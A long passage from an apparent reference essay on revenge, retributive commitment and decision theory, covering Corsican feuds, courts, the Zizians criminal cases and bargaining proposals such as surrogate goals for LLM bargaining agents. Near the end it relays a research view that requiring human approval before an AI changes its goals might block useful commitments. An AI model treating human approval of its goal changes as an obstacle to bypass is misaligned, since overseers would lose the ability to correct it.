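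Impartiality is harder to commit to, because B can't make herself neutral by promising to be, but she can let someone else decide. X and Y, who fought over the 15 days of computer time, might each have committed to punishing only what an arbitrator ruled to be bullying. Whichever side's idea of fairness the arbitrator chose, both would have been far better off than they were after their war. But they would have needed to agree on the arbitrator before they met, and an agent that expects others to give in has little to gain from arbitration.

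B also needs a stopping point, but A has less to fear if he knows about it. A judge could help by ending the dispute for both at once, provided the judge could also punish whoever reopened it.

Someone who commits to retaliate has good reason to state a general rule, as Nozick's agents of retribution do, because people can't adapt to a rule they don't know. She has less reason to give up the pleasure of revenge, since it makes her threats believable, though it may also lead her to go further than she intended.

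### Vendettas in Corsica

Nineteenth-century Corsica allows a partial test of Nozick's prediction. In *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, Wilson (2019) counts at least 65 feuds over the century. Between 1826 and 1831, crimes against the person were nine times as common in Corsica as in the rest of France. Around 1890, its homicide rate was still four or five times that of the Seine, the department with the second-highest rate.

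The quarrels often involved property before anyone died. In one widow's lament, her husband's enemies pull down his walls, burn his barn, cut down his trees and then kill his sleeping oxen. That day he announces that he has had enough and will avenge the blood of his oxen.

Nozick's account does not fit Corsica closely. It implies that one killing would usually have led to another, but the sociologist Roger Gould, in *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, used court records to show that people rarely avenged murders. They typically took revenge when several people had collaborated in the original attack, or when the attackers had harmed someone who had no part in the dispute.

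Avengers also chose their targets more carefully than they would have in a war between families. They rarely went beyond the killer's nuclear family. Within the wider group, they targeted people for specific acts of solidarity with the killer rather than holding all his relatives responsible. Avengers who did attack a more distant relative of the killer were themselves correspondingly distant relatives of the victim. Gould concludes that the victim's family was showing it could stick together as well as the offender's side had.

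Suppose a man kills his neighbour in a quarrel over a boundary, and nobody helps him. On Gould's account, the neighbour's family would probably not retaliate. If the killer's cousin had held the neighbour down, the family would have faced an attack by a group, and one of the dead man's cousins might then go after the cousin who had helped. Retaliating only when the killer had help would be a retributive commitment with a narrow trigger, and it would give relatives a reason to stay out of one another's fights.

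The avenger risks his life, while the whole family gains from its reputation, which helps explain why revenge is rare. A family might be better off if someone took revenge, but each member would prefer that someone else did it. In *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity*, Gould observes that most studies of group conflict overlook this problem and so overestimate how often groups will fight.

Social pressure could push a reluctant avenger into acting. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Norms of Revenge* (1990), begins by contrasting rational people, who let bygones be bygones, with avengers, who refuse to. He describes the Corsican *rimbecco*, a public reproach to a man who had not avenged a relative. It could be a remark or just a contemptuous smile, and it might come at any time. A man who expects years of this may find revenge less painful. Social pressure removes the shopkeeper's difficulty,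 since failing to punish now has bad consequences too, but it also makes it harder to forgive.

Elster and Gould seem to contradict each other about Corsica. Elster relies on accounts of what Corsicans demanded of one another, and Gould on records of what they did, so Gould has better evidence of how often they took revenge. Both could be right if people reproached a man for not avenging a killing mainly when it had been an insult to his whole family.

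Broadstreet's *Revenge*, a social scientist's article, takes Gould's findings as a sign that revenge played a strategic part in keeping order. This slightly overstates the evidence. A threat that people seldom carry out may still deter, but Corsica's homicide rate suggests that this one didn't deter very well. Corsica also wasn't a true state of nature, since France had courts on the island, whose records Gould used. Arrests may have prevented some revenge killings or made them seem unnecessary.

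Families could also end a feud by signing a peace treaty. These treaties had the force of law when Genoa ruled the island, and French governors and prefects had to accept the custom after force and emergency laws had failed. With a treaty, both families knew when the feud was over, which Nozick thought private avengers could never securely know. The treaties show that two sides can stop without first agreeing who was right, but they don't refute Nozick, because their legal force came from a government. Writing about blood feuds in twentieth-century Albania, Resta (2015) argues in *Vendetta. Theory and practice of conflicts resolution* that the values behind feuding are negotiable and that people keep modifying them. People who could renegotiate the rules were less tightly bound than the agents in Kokotajlo's example.

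### Why victims let a court punish for them

A court can break the sequence at several points. It decides what happened, so the parties no longer act on conflicting accounts. Officials who belong to neither family carry out the sentence, and the offender's relatives usually can't retaliate against a whole state. In the cheating game, B expected to lose 28 once she started punishing, if half of her punishments provoked revenge and she answered every time. If a court punished instead, with the same loss to her per punishment, and only 2% of offenders took revenge on her, her expected loss would fall to about 4.5.

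Courts also make it easier to commit oneself in advance. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, victims had to bring criminal cases at their own expense. The legal scholar Kenworthey Bilz, in *The Puzzle of Delegated Revenge*, describes the thousands of prosecution associations that arose there. Merchants paid into a common fund, which paid to prosecute anyone who committed a crime against a member. The shopkeeper's detective agency would have worked in much the same way, but without a court to decide whether the accused was guilty. Bilz notes that an association could still do better by threatening to prosecute and then saving its money, so it is not obvious why the threats were credible.

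These benefits explain why a society would want courts, but Bilz asks why victims are satisfied with them. She argues that a crime lowers the victim's standing and that punishment by others restores it. If John punches her, she can punch him back, but it would mean more if her friends punished him on her behalf, because that would show they thought she was worth defending.

Bilz tested part of this in experiments, some of which asked people to imagine a crime against themselves. Participants thought more highly of a victim when the offender was punished and less highly when he went unpunished. In one study, they thought less of a rape victim when the rapist pleaded guilty to a nonsexual offence, even though it carried the same prison term. These results show that punishment affects a victim's standing, but not that it makes her give up revenge.

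A 1978 experiment that Bilz discusses comes closer to doing so. An actor insulted each participant, who could later give him electric shocks for mistakes on a learning task. In between, the experimenter scolded the actor for the insult, scolded him for arriving late, or said nothing. Participants punished the actor less severely if he had been scolded for the insult, but scolding him for lateness made no significant difference, so it wasn't enough that he had got into trouble. The insult and the reply were both mild, however, and the result might not hold for a murder.

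The case of Sharon Sellitto follows the same pattern. A jury convicted Charles Ng of eleven murders but could not agree about a twelfth, that of her brother Paul Cosner. Ng received a death sentence anyway. Sellitto spent years asking for another trial, which prosecutors rejected as too expensive. She then obtained a short court order stating that Ng and an accomplice appeared to have murdered her brother, and said it took away much of the hurt. Someone who only wanted Ng to suffer would have gained nothing from the order.

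Bilz admits that much of her evidence is anecdotal, but her theory fits well with what Gould found in Corsica. Revenge by relatives there showed that the victim had people behind him, and in Bilz's account a court conviction can show the same thing. This would explain why it is so difficult to stop private revenge by force alone. Families who can no longer take revenge lose a way of showing that their dead mattered, unless they believe that the court speaks for them.

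### Where delegation fails

Sometimes people take revenge even when a court is likely to convict. In 1993, Ellie Nessler shot a man dead at his trial for molesting her son and three other boys, although prosecutors had a strong case. Such killings are rare enough in the United States to make national news.

Whole communities may reject the state's courts if they don't regard the state as their own. Bilz points to parts of Pakistan and Afghanistan where people take disputes to tribal councils instead. They are willing to let others punish for them, but they want to choose who does it. Courts can also stop looking impartial if they let one side carry out the sentence. When Saddam Hussein was hanged in 2006, his executioners shouted political slogans that linked them to a militia, and the public was outraged. His supporters could then see the execution as revenge by their enemies.

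A court may even make matters worse at first, because it punishes the avenger as well as the original offender. Broadstreet describes a game-theoretic model of a large group in which people rarely deal with the same person twice but gossip about one another. One stable arrangement is a culture of honour, in which people punish cheats and exploit anyone who fails to punish. In another, people avoid known cheats. Courts work well alongside avoidance, since both discourage cheating. In a culture of honour, a new court discourages the avengers who kept cheats in check, so cheating may increase for a time. People in such a culture therefore have less reason to accept courts.

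A study of 192 societies by Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton found that blood revenge was much more common where there was no institutional justice. People may take revenge because they have no courts, but according to the model, their reliance on revenge may also be a reason they have none. The correlation doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Delegation also requires someone to delegate to. Locke answered the objection that no state of nature had ever existed by saying that the rulers of independent states were in one with each other. Each state still judges its own case, and so would Kavka's superpower if its warning system reported an attack.

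## The Zizians: retaliation defended by decision theory

The American group that outsiders call the Zizians lived under a government with working courts, but investigators have linked its members to six deaths since 2022. Some LessWrong users have suggested that a version of timeless decision theory helped cause the violence.

The group formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger from the rationalist community around LessWrong and similar blogs. It has no more than a dozen members, according to New Humanist. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult (WTOP News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians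 group is charged in the killings*, 2026).

### The deaths and the charges

| Event | Who died | Who faces charges | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Two members, for murder and attempted murder | Trial provisionally set for January 2027 |
| Shooting at a house, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, for murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
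| Killing of the same landlord, California, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | One member, for murder | Untried in February 2026 |
| Shootout after a traffic stop, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Border agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |

Two of the six dead belonged to the group. Lind shot one of his alleged attackers, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Lind survived the attack, but someone killed him shortly before he was due to testify about it. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reported in January 2026 that a member of the group was charged with killing him.

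None of the cases had gone to trial by February 2026. Youngblut could face the death penalty. The defence disputes the official account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September the judge told the lawyers she was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). The Pennsylvania prosecutor has said of the case against Michelle Zajko that "we don't have a smoking gun" (PhillyVoice, 2026, *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing*). The date for the California trial comes from *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* by Ngo, a journalist openly hostile to the group.

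Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any killing. She faces a federal charge of possessing firearms and ammunition while a fugitive, and The Baltimore Banner reported that she pleaded not guilty. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), which covers a hearing on 12 November 2026, confirms both points. On 24 November the judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger (Ngo, *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*).

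### The quarrel with the subletter

LaSota described a small quarrel of her own in a blog post about the group's attempt to live on boats. She was sharing a home with a subletter who, by her account, was violent and wanted to drive her out. She showed the police a bruise, and they told her she couldn't prove anything. She and others also complained to the landlord and to the child protection service. After moving out, she heard that the authorities had taken the man's child away, and was satisfied. When she then heard that he had got the child back, she considered wrecking his car's engine at night. She decided against it and kept the episode as a story to tell. She wrote that, until she published the post, she had given him no further sign that she was behind what had happened to him.

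A participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion used this story to explain LaSota's reasoning. On this account, LaSota rejected CDT and thought one should retaliate even when it makes matters worse, if doing so predictably keeps the situation from arising. The revenge must be severe enough that the wrongdoer would have behaved if he had known it was coming. It doesn't matter whether he ever finds out who did it.

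LaSota's words support only part of this. She wrote of "a deontological obligation not to let him profit by aggression", meaning a duty that holds whatever the consequences. Such a duty would require her only to cancel his gain. If he saved $1,000 by driving her out, a loss of slightly over $1,000 would be enough, and the participant suspected that a ruined engine would cost him much more than the rent at stake. She also left the car alone, which is evidence against the idea that she was following a rule that required revenge. A self-described follower later said in a podcast that LaSota did not believe one should always escalate, although other readers of the blog thought this follower had misunderstood it in several places.

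### What secret revenge can deter

Retaliation can still deter people when it is carried out in secret. A gang known for burning the shops of informers can set each fire anonymously and still frighten people, because everyone knows the gang's policy. Under timeless and updateless decision theories, the policy may not even need to be announced, since the wrongdoer may predict it. But it can deter him only if he predicts it before he acts. Otherwise he may not recognize the retaliation even afterwards, and may blame the petrol when he finds his engine dead.

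Suppose 100 people like the subletter each have a chance to drive out the same housemate, which would cost her $1,000 each time. They hardly know her, so they judge her mainly by their beliefs about housemates in general. If she is lenient, 3 of them hold back. If her policy is secret revenge, 5 hold back, because two more happen to guess her policy correctly. Leniency costs her $97,000. Revenge costs her $95,000 plus the cost of 95 acts of revenge, so it pays only if each act costs her less than about $21.

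The result is very different among people who know her. If all 100 had read her blog and taken it seriously, perhaps 63 would hold back. She would then lose $37,000 plus the cost of 37 acts of revenge, and the policy would leave her better off as long as each act cost her less than about $1,600. The reasoning attributed to LaSota therefore has some force in a small circle whose members study each other's decision theories, but very little among strangers, who are the people most likely to be surprised by it.

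Making revenge harsher does little to make up for its being unpredictable. If a man stands to gain $1,000 by wronging someone and puts the chance of revenge at 2%, he would need to fear a loss of more than $50,000 to be deterred, and if he never thinks of revenge, no threat will deter him. Someone who believes in a policy of retaliation and keeps being wronged may conclude that she has been too mild, when the problem is that nobody knew about her policy. Testing whether a wrongdoer would have behaved "if he had known" hides this problem, because the test assumes the knowledge he lacked.

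LaSota could have made herself easier to predict by announcing that she wrecked the cars of people who mistreated her, but that would also have given the police reason to suspect her. Secrecy protects the avenger from punishment but weakens the deterrent, which was the reason for the revenge.

### Police, courts and people who predict nobody

Even a small legal risk can push the expected cost of revenge above a limit of $21. If an act of revenge carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a criminal case that would cost the avenger $50,000, the expected cost of that case is $50. For a serious assault, the chance of arrest is far higher and the avenger may spend decades in prison. A policy calculated as though only two people were involved leaves out most of the avenger's expected losses.

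The man with the ruined car may also retaliate. If he guesses correctly who did it, the avenger has to take his retaliation into account, as B did in the cheating game. Or he may guess wrongly and attack an innocent neighbour. The neighbour would then have a real grievance, and the secret revenge would have started a feud between two people who had no quarrel.

Police officers are especially hard to deter in this way. An officer who stops a car usually knows nothing about the driver's views on decision theory and follows the same routine with everyone. The state also has its own policy of sending more officers when someone resists. It deals with thousands of people and can't give way to the few who would rather fight. A later LessWrong comment made a similar point, that the group's reasoning about escalation fails when the people causing the harm aren't acting strategically. Someone who follows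 it gets hurt by actions that weren't aimed at them and gains no influence over anyone.

An updateless agent with reasonable beliefs would seldom choose a policy of violent resistance under a functioning government. To choose one, it would have to believe that the authorities could predict its resistance and would leave it alone as a result. This doesn't settle what happened in Vermont, where the facts of the shooting are still in dispute.

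### Whether the theory or its misuse was at fault

People who blame the theory can point out that it removes an ordinary restraint. Most people planning revenge eventually ask what good it would do now, and the answer often stops them. Someone who has learned to see this as the wrong question has one less reason to stop. According to New Humanist, most rationalists treated such ideas as thought experiments, whereas LaSota and her associates gained a reputation for taking them literally. The participant who retold the story of the subletter thought other rationalist organisations claimed to follow timeless or updateless theories but in practice behaved like followers of CDT.

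Another argument for this reading is that the group's better-known beliefs explain too little. Many people are committed vegans or anarchists, and very few of them kill anyone. One participant in the later discussion added that every charitable explanation he had seen for the group's more imprudent acts relied on its esoteric ideas. But another participant saw no difference in kind between the Zizians and the Bonnot Gang (anarchist robbers in France before the First World War) or the Red Army Faction in West Germany. Those groups were violent without decision theory, so the theory isn't necessary for violence of this sort, though it might still have contributed in this case.

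Defenders of the theory say the group misunderstood it. In the 2023 discussion, one argued that what people do without much thought is already closer to updateless decision theory than to CDT. People repay favours to those they will never meet again, and go to some trouble to complain about a cheat. On this view, anyone who thinks the newer theories require people to act radically differently from how they ordinarily do has usually made a serious mistake.

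The mistake would be about facts. In FDT, the link between an agent's decision and other people's predictions of it is called subjunctive dependence, and according to a later comment, its strength can be tested empirically. It is weak in most everyday situations. In the example of the 100 housemates, the theory stayed the same and only the number who read the avenger correctly changed.

New Humanist invites the same error by likening timeless decision theory (TDT) to Kant's categorical imperative. It says that both consider whether the outcome would be good if everyone made the same choice, regardless of circumstances. But TDT has an agent consider only the places where its own decision process is run or predicted, and a stranger who has never thought about the agent does neither. If everyone punished aggressors, there might well be fewer of them, so a reader who takes the theory to be about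 what everyone should do can favor punishment without finding out who is actually predicting their decisions.

The alleged choice of victims is also hard to derive from any decision theory. If a group that regards meat-eating as akin to murder also believes in escalating every conflict, one would expect its main targets to be the people who run the meat industry. If the charges are true, the Zizians instead attacked a landlord, a border agent and one member's parents. One commenter suggested that this reflects the ordinary human tendency to care most about what happens in one's own life.

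The defenders are right about what the theory recommends, but the theory may still have had some influence. It has no general method for working out what depends on an agent's decision, so a reader has to guess how many people are predicting her. A comment in the later discussion suggests that some readers would guess too high because people model others on themselves, and someone who thinks constantly about threats and blackmail may assume that everybody else does too. Another comment rejected the claim that LaSota had "done the math", since FDT isn't fully formalised and the finished parts take enormous amounts of computation. With no calculation to check, a person who already wanted revenge could adopt the theory, assume that she was highly predictable, and conclude that the theory recommended revenge.

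### What is known about motive

Even if the defendants did what prosecutors allege, their reasons may have had little to do with deterrence. FOX 29's *Delaware County woman charged in 2022 New Years Eve shooting of parents* (2026) reports that the authorities had released no details of a possible motive when they brought the charges in the Pennsylvania case. Lind died shortly before he was due to testify, which raises the possibility that someone wanted to silence him. A follower of CDT could also act on that motive, because silencing a witness is a way to change the future.

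LaSota's moral views offer another possible explanation. She wrote that people's core values were, as far as she could tell, "hardly mutable at all". One longtime reader of the blog thought the group believed that nearly everyone is irredeemably evil, and that this justified violence against them. A person who believed that might attack others for what they were, without caring whether the attack deterred anyone.

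It is also uncertain how far the blog shows what the defendants thought. The same reader distinguished two meanings of "Zizian": someone who sympathises with LaSota's writing, and a member of an alleged criminal network. In his view, the follower who gave the podcast interview was a Zizian only in the first sense, so her account of the ideas is weak evidence about anyone facing charges. Even the defendants who knew the blog well may have acted for other reasons. New Humanist points to the group's poverty and isolation, and to its trans members' sense of exclusion. The journalist Io Dodds, whom it interviewed, speaks of a "little alarm" that goes off in most people when a chain of logical steps leads to a monstrous conclusion. Some of the group may have learned to silence it, and many different theories could then have led them to the same conclusion.

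The best evidence for the decision-theoretic explanation would be a message or testimony showing that someone expected potential enemies to predict the violence and behave better because of it. No such evidence has been made public yet. PhillyVoice reports that investigators recovered a list from Michelle Zajko of mistakes made around the time of her parents' deaths, such as leaving shell casings behind. The list, if genuine, concerns how to avoid being caught and contains no reason for the killings.

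## Refusing an unfair share without starting a feud

The revenge policy attributed to LaSota relies on harsh penalties, but several writers on decision theory have proposed ways to make a wrong unprofitable without trying to hurt whoever commits it.

Suppose Emma and Felix can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. Each thinks $60 is their fair share. If both have committed to refusing anything less, they get nothing, because their demands add up to $120. If Felix always gives in to avoid this, he gets $40, and everyone who hears about it has a reason to claim that their fair share is $60, or even $90.

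### Accepting slightly less than two times in three

Yudkowsky proposes refusing unfair offers with some probability. Suppose Emma demands $60, and Felix can either accept the remaining $40 or leave them both with nothing. Felix thinks she is due $40, so he accepts with a probability slightly below 40/60. Emma then expects just under $40, so she gains nothing by demanding $60 instead of $40. Felix expects just under $26.67. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* worked out these figures.

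In general, if Felix thinks Emma's fair share is F and she demands a larger amount D, he accepts with a probability slightly below F/D.

| Emma demands | Felix accepts | Emma expects | Felix expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | always | $40 | $60 |
| $50 | just under 80% | just under $40 | just under $40 |
| $60 | just under 67% | just under $40 | just under $26.67 |
| $80 | just under 50% | just under $40 | just under $10 |

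Felix should increase the shortfall a little as Emma's demand grows, so that she always does slightly worse by demanding more. He loses a lot when she demands too much, but far less than he would by always refusing.

Felix's refusals take away only what Emma would have gained by overreaching. He doesn't look for outcomes she would hate, and being angry gives him no reason to refuse more often. If Emma knows the rule, she can treat a refusal as the result of an honest disagreement rather than an attack to avenge. She can also use the same rule on him. As in generous tit for tat, forgiveness is left to chance, so the two of them needn't agree about who was right.

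Yudkowsky had proposed the underlying principle earlier, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. One should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. In his example, one player considers a deal fair if it gives both players 12, and each gets 8 if they don't cooperate. That player should refuse a deal that gives him 11 and the other 13, because accepting it would reward the other for having a convenient idea of fairness. He can safely accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other.

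This version doesn't require randomizing if the parties can throw money away. Felix might list the deals he would accept, starting with $60 for himself and $40 for Emma, then $50 and $39, then $38 each. If Emma's list is the same with the roles reversed, the only deal on both lists is $38 each, which wastes $24 of the $100.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers its fair share. Emma and Felix would then get $40 each and waste only $20. But Emma's share would depend entirely on Felix's opinion, so she could claim that the whole $100 was rightfully hers, leave him with nothing, and still collect her $40. Another commenter used the name "pirates" for agents who do this whenever it costs them nothing. Under Yudkowsky's declining list, they would get less money themselves if they did this.

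The same commenter thought that adding such a penalty was blackmail, but worth giving in to because complying costs nothing. The objection has some merit, since Felix does threaten to destroy money to influence Emma, and the threat is a small retributive commitment. Unlike most such commitments, it is limited, because Emma never expects to get much less than Felix thinks she deserves.

### What Felix has to know

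Felix needs to know what a refusal would cost Emma to set the right probability. Yudkowsky stresses that one must consider the other side's costs and other opportunities. If Emma could get $30 from someone else after a refusal, accepting two times in three would bring her an average of $50. To hold her average to $40, Felix would have to accept less than one time in three.

He also has to stand by a refusal. If Emma could ask for $60 and then ask for $40 whenever he refused, she would average about $53. But a refusal he can't reverse is a problem when Emma has a good reason to make a second offer, such as learning that the deal is worth less to her than she thought.

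Emma also has to know the rule, or it can't affect what she asks for. One commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* argued that if she does know it, Felix doesn't need randomness and could just commit to a minimum. The reply was that randomness helps when both sides have committed to minimums that add up to more than $100. The commenter is right if Felix can commit first and be sure that Emma hasn't, but few people are in that position.

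The rule also has the shopkeeper's problem, since Felix loses $40 each time the dice roll requires him to refuse. He needs a binding commitment, or a theory such as UDT, to make Emma believe that he will refuse one time in three. According to the reference article *ultimatum game*, nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory. Yudkowsky suggested it informally, as a guess about how agents who can predict each other might behave.

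The rule also depends on what other people do, because the more of them always accept unfair demands, the more often everyone else has to refuse. Suppose Felix accepts 65% of demands for $60, but Emma can't tell him apart from the one person in ten who always accepts. She then expects $41.10 from demanding $60, which is more than she would get from a fair demand. To deter her, Felix would have to accept less than 63% of the time, or less than about 52% if three people in ten always accepted.

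In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people would accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time and an offer of $2 about 62% of the time. In one experiment the article cites, people accepted these offers 79% and 27% of the time. The article calls this pattern more vengeful than Yudkowsky's rule but suggests it could make sense among people who will often take a bad offer.

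### Repayment instead of pain

Felix might not get the chance to refuse. Suppose Emma takes $60 and leaves him $40. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* recommends that someone in his position look for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, not to make the wrongdoer suffer. Felix would therefore try to recover $20. If he instead smashed $20 worth of Emma's property, she would lose just as much, but he would still have only $40.

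The post borrows from the law of restitution and damages but goes a little further than repayment. If someone gains $100,000 by an act that costs a stranger $20,000, and the two couldn't negotiate beforehand, the post suggests repaying the $20,000 and splitting the remaining $80,000 evenly. The stranger would receive $60,000, roughly the price he might have asked for his consent. Because such a debt has a definite size, the penalty for a wrong can't grow without limit.

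A commenter objected that people often can't repair the harm, and the post concedes this for losses such as a destroyed work of art. Repayment also deters only wrongdoers who are usually caught. If Felix notices one overcharge in four and recovers $20 each time, Emma still gains an average of $15 per attempt. To remove that gain, he would have to take $80 each time he caught her. The commenter pointed out that thieves seldom have enough money to pay for the offences nobody noticed, so people punish them in other ways. If this was Emma's only offence, she would also have paid $60 more than she took, and that kind of excess starts feuds in Nozick's state of nature.

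A defender of the post replied that it describes how to search for a response, looking first for whatever prevents a recurrence and choosing punishment only if nothing else works. The commenter didn't object to looking, but thought that in many cases society hadn't found anything else that works. The commenter also said that the post doesn't account for power, since its games let each side enforce what it considers fair. If Emma can keep the whole $100 and Felix can do nothing about it, he won't recover anything by calling it a debt.

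Repayment doesn't settle the baseline either. Emma thinks the $60 was hers, so when Felix takes $20, she sees a theft and takes it back. The money only changes hands, so the quarrel destroys no more than the cost of each seizure. But if each seizure costs $5 and both people add that cost to what they take, Felix takes $25, Emma takes $30, and Felix takes $35. They are then in a cycle of revenge, though both believe they are only collecting debts.

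### Bargaining as before, with a cheaper way to fail

Suppose Emma and Felix will fight over the $100 if their talks fail. Each has an even chance of winning and the fight destroys $40, so each expects $30 from it. They could agree in advance to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to toss a coin for the whole $100 instead of fighting. Each would then expect $50 if the talks failed, and nothing would change if they succeeded.

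A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how people bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory but instead accept a lottery, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth $100, fighting would destroy $40 of that value, and Emma would beat Felix 70% of the time, then she expects $70 from the lottery and $42 from fighting, while he expects $30 and $18. Both can accept the lottery without agreeing on what a fair split would be.

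However, making failure less harmful can make people bolder. When failure meant a fight worth $30 to Emma, she did better to accept $40 from an opponent who wouldn't offer more. A coin toss is worth $50 to her, so she no longer has any reason to accept $40. This does no harm as long as every dispute ends in a coin toss. But if she demands more because she expects one, and then meets somebody who won't take part, she is more likely to end up in a real fight.

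DiGiovanni and colleagues study whether self-interested players would accept such improvements when computer programs that can read each other's code bargain for them. Each program works out the outcome if both sides stuck to their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original plan. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least up to a guaranteed minimum, which is the lowest payoff the player could get in any efficient outcome (one where nobody could gain without someone else losing).

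The guarantee protects Emma and Felix less than it might seem to. Giving Emma the whole $100 is efficient, so Felix's minimum is $0, the same as he would get if the negotiation failed. If the only efficient outcomes were a 60–40 split in either direction, the minimum would be $40 each. The guarantee also helps when each side has committed to punishing the other. If those punishments would have left both of them at −$50, renegotiating would at least bring them back to $0.

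### A harmless target for a threat

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI bargaining agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the threat fails, Bob's business is unharmed.

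Suppose an AI agent bargains for Emma, and Felix demands $60. If the agent refuses, he will spend $10 to do $50 of damage to her property. The agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. Emma now has the agent treat Felix burning $10 as just as bad as that damage.

| | Felix threatens damage | Felix threatens to burn $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (70%) | Emma $40, Felix $60 | Emma $40, Felix $60 |
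| Agent refuses (30%) | Emma −$50, Felix −$10 | Emma $0, Felix −$10 |
| Average | Emma $13, Felix $39 | Emma $28, Felix $39 |

Emma gains $15 on average and Felix loses nothing, so he has no reason to resist the change or to cooperate with it. Emma could give him a reason to cooperate by having the agent treat the burning of $9 as seriously as $50 worth of damage, which would raise his average to $39.30. But if he suspects that the agent doesn't really mind money being burned, he will go back to threatening her property.

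Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive harmless one. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a harmless threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The tests measured whether a model responds alike to the two kinds of threat, but not whether anyone making threats would trust it enough to switch targets, which the whole scheme depends on.

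Surrogate goals leave Emma as open to extortion as before, since she still loses $60 whenever her agent gives in. They also don't necessarily prevent revenge. If the agent is instructed to avenge every threat that Felix carries out, and treats the burning of $10 as seriously as real damage, it should avenge the burning too. Emma would have to redirect her retaliation at something harmless as well.

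### When agents would accept such an agreement

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for studying these ideas. One of its examples closely resembles the case of Emma and Felix. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. Making the demand conditional doesn't obviously help, for the reason Soto gave about the game of chicken.

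Agents can all decline an improvement even when it would benefit everyone. DiGiovanni describes three worries that might lead an agent to decline. The other side might take part but bargain harder because failure would do less harm. It might stay out and bargain harder against those who take part. Or the two sides might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

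The 2024 results show that agents can avoid all three, but only under certain conditions. The agents must commit independently, so that neither reacts to the other's announcement. They must expect that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. And each must be able to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, because otherwise it can't tell whether the other has raised its demands. The Center wants to learn which of these conditions are necessary. DiGiovanni says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

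There are two proposed tests of whether an agent's demands are honest. Participation independence requires Emma to ask for what she would have asked for if Felix had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires her to ask for what she would have chosen if she had known from the start that he would refuse. She could pass the first test but fail the second, for example by demanding $60 from everybody only because she expects most people to agree to a coin toss, when she would otherwise have demanded $50. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to pass the second test.

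The conditions also assume that each side knows the stakes. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider a country that could avoid a war by proving its strength, but would expose a weak point if it let inspectors in. A peaceful deal can become possible if countries commit to disclosing secrets only to a partner that has made a suitable commitment of its own. But the deal depends on a policy of punishing anyone who deviates. In the simplest version, any unexpected commitment counts as a deviation and could set off the punishment, even if it would have led to the same behaviour. The paper also describes a version that uses computer programs and is meant to be more robust.

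DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements without much help, but isn't confident that they will. An early system might hastily make a commitment that rules them out. Its developers might also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding the system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, study the open questions about incentives, and prepare AI systems to help with the research. The Center reported some first tests of models in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) and said that it had very few people to work on the agenda.

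### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol is for cases where two agents bind themselves without seeing each other's choice. The agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. The name comes from a version of the game of chicken in which each driver's discarded steering wheel flies back, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

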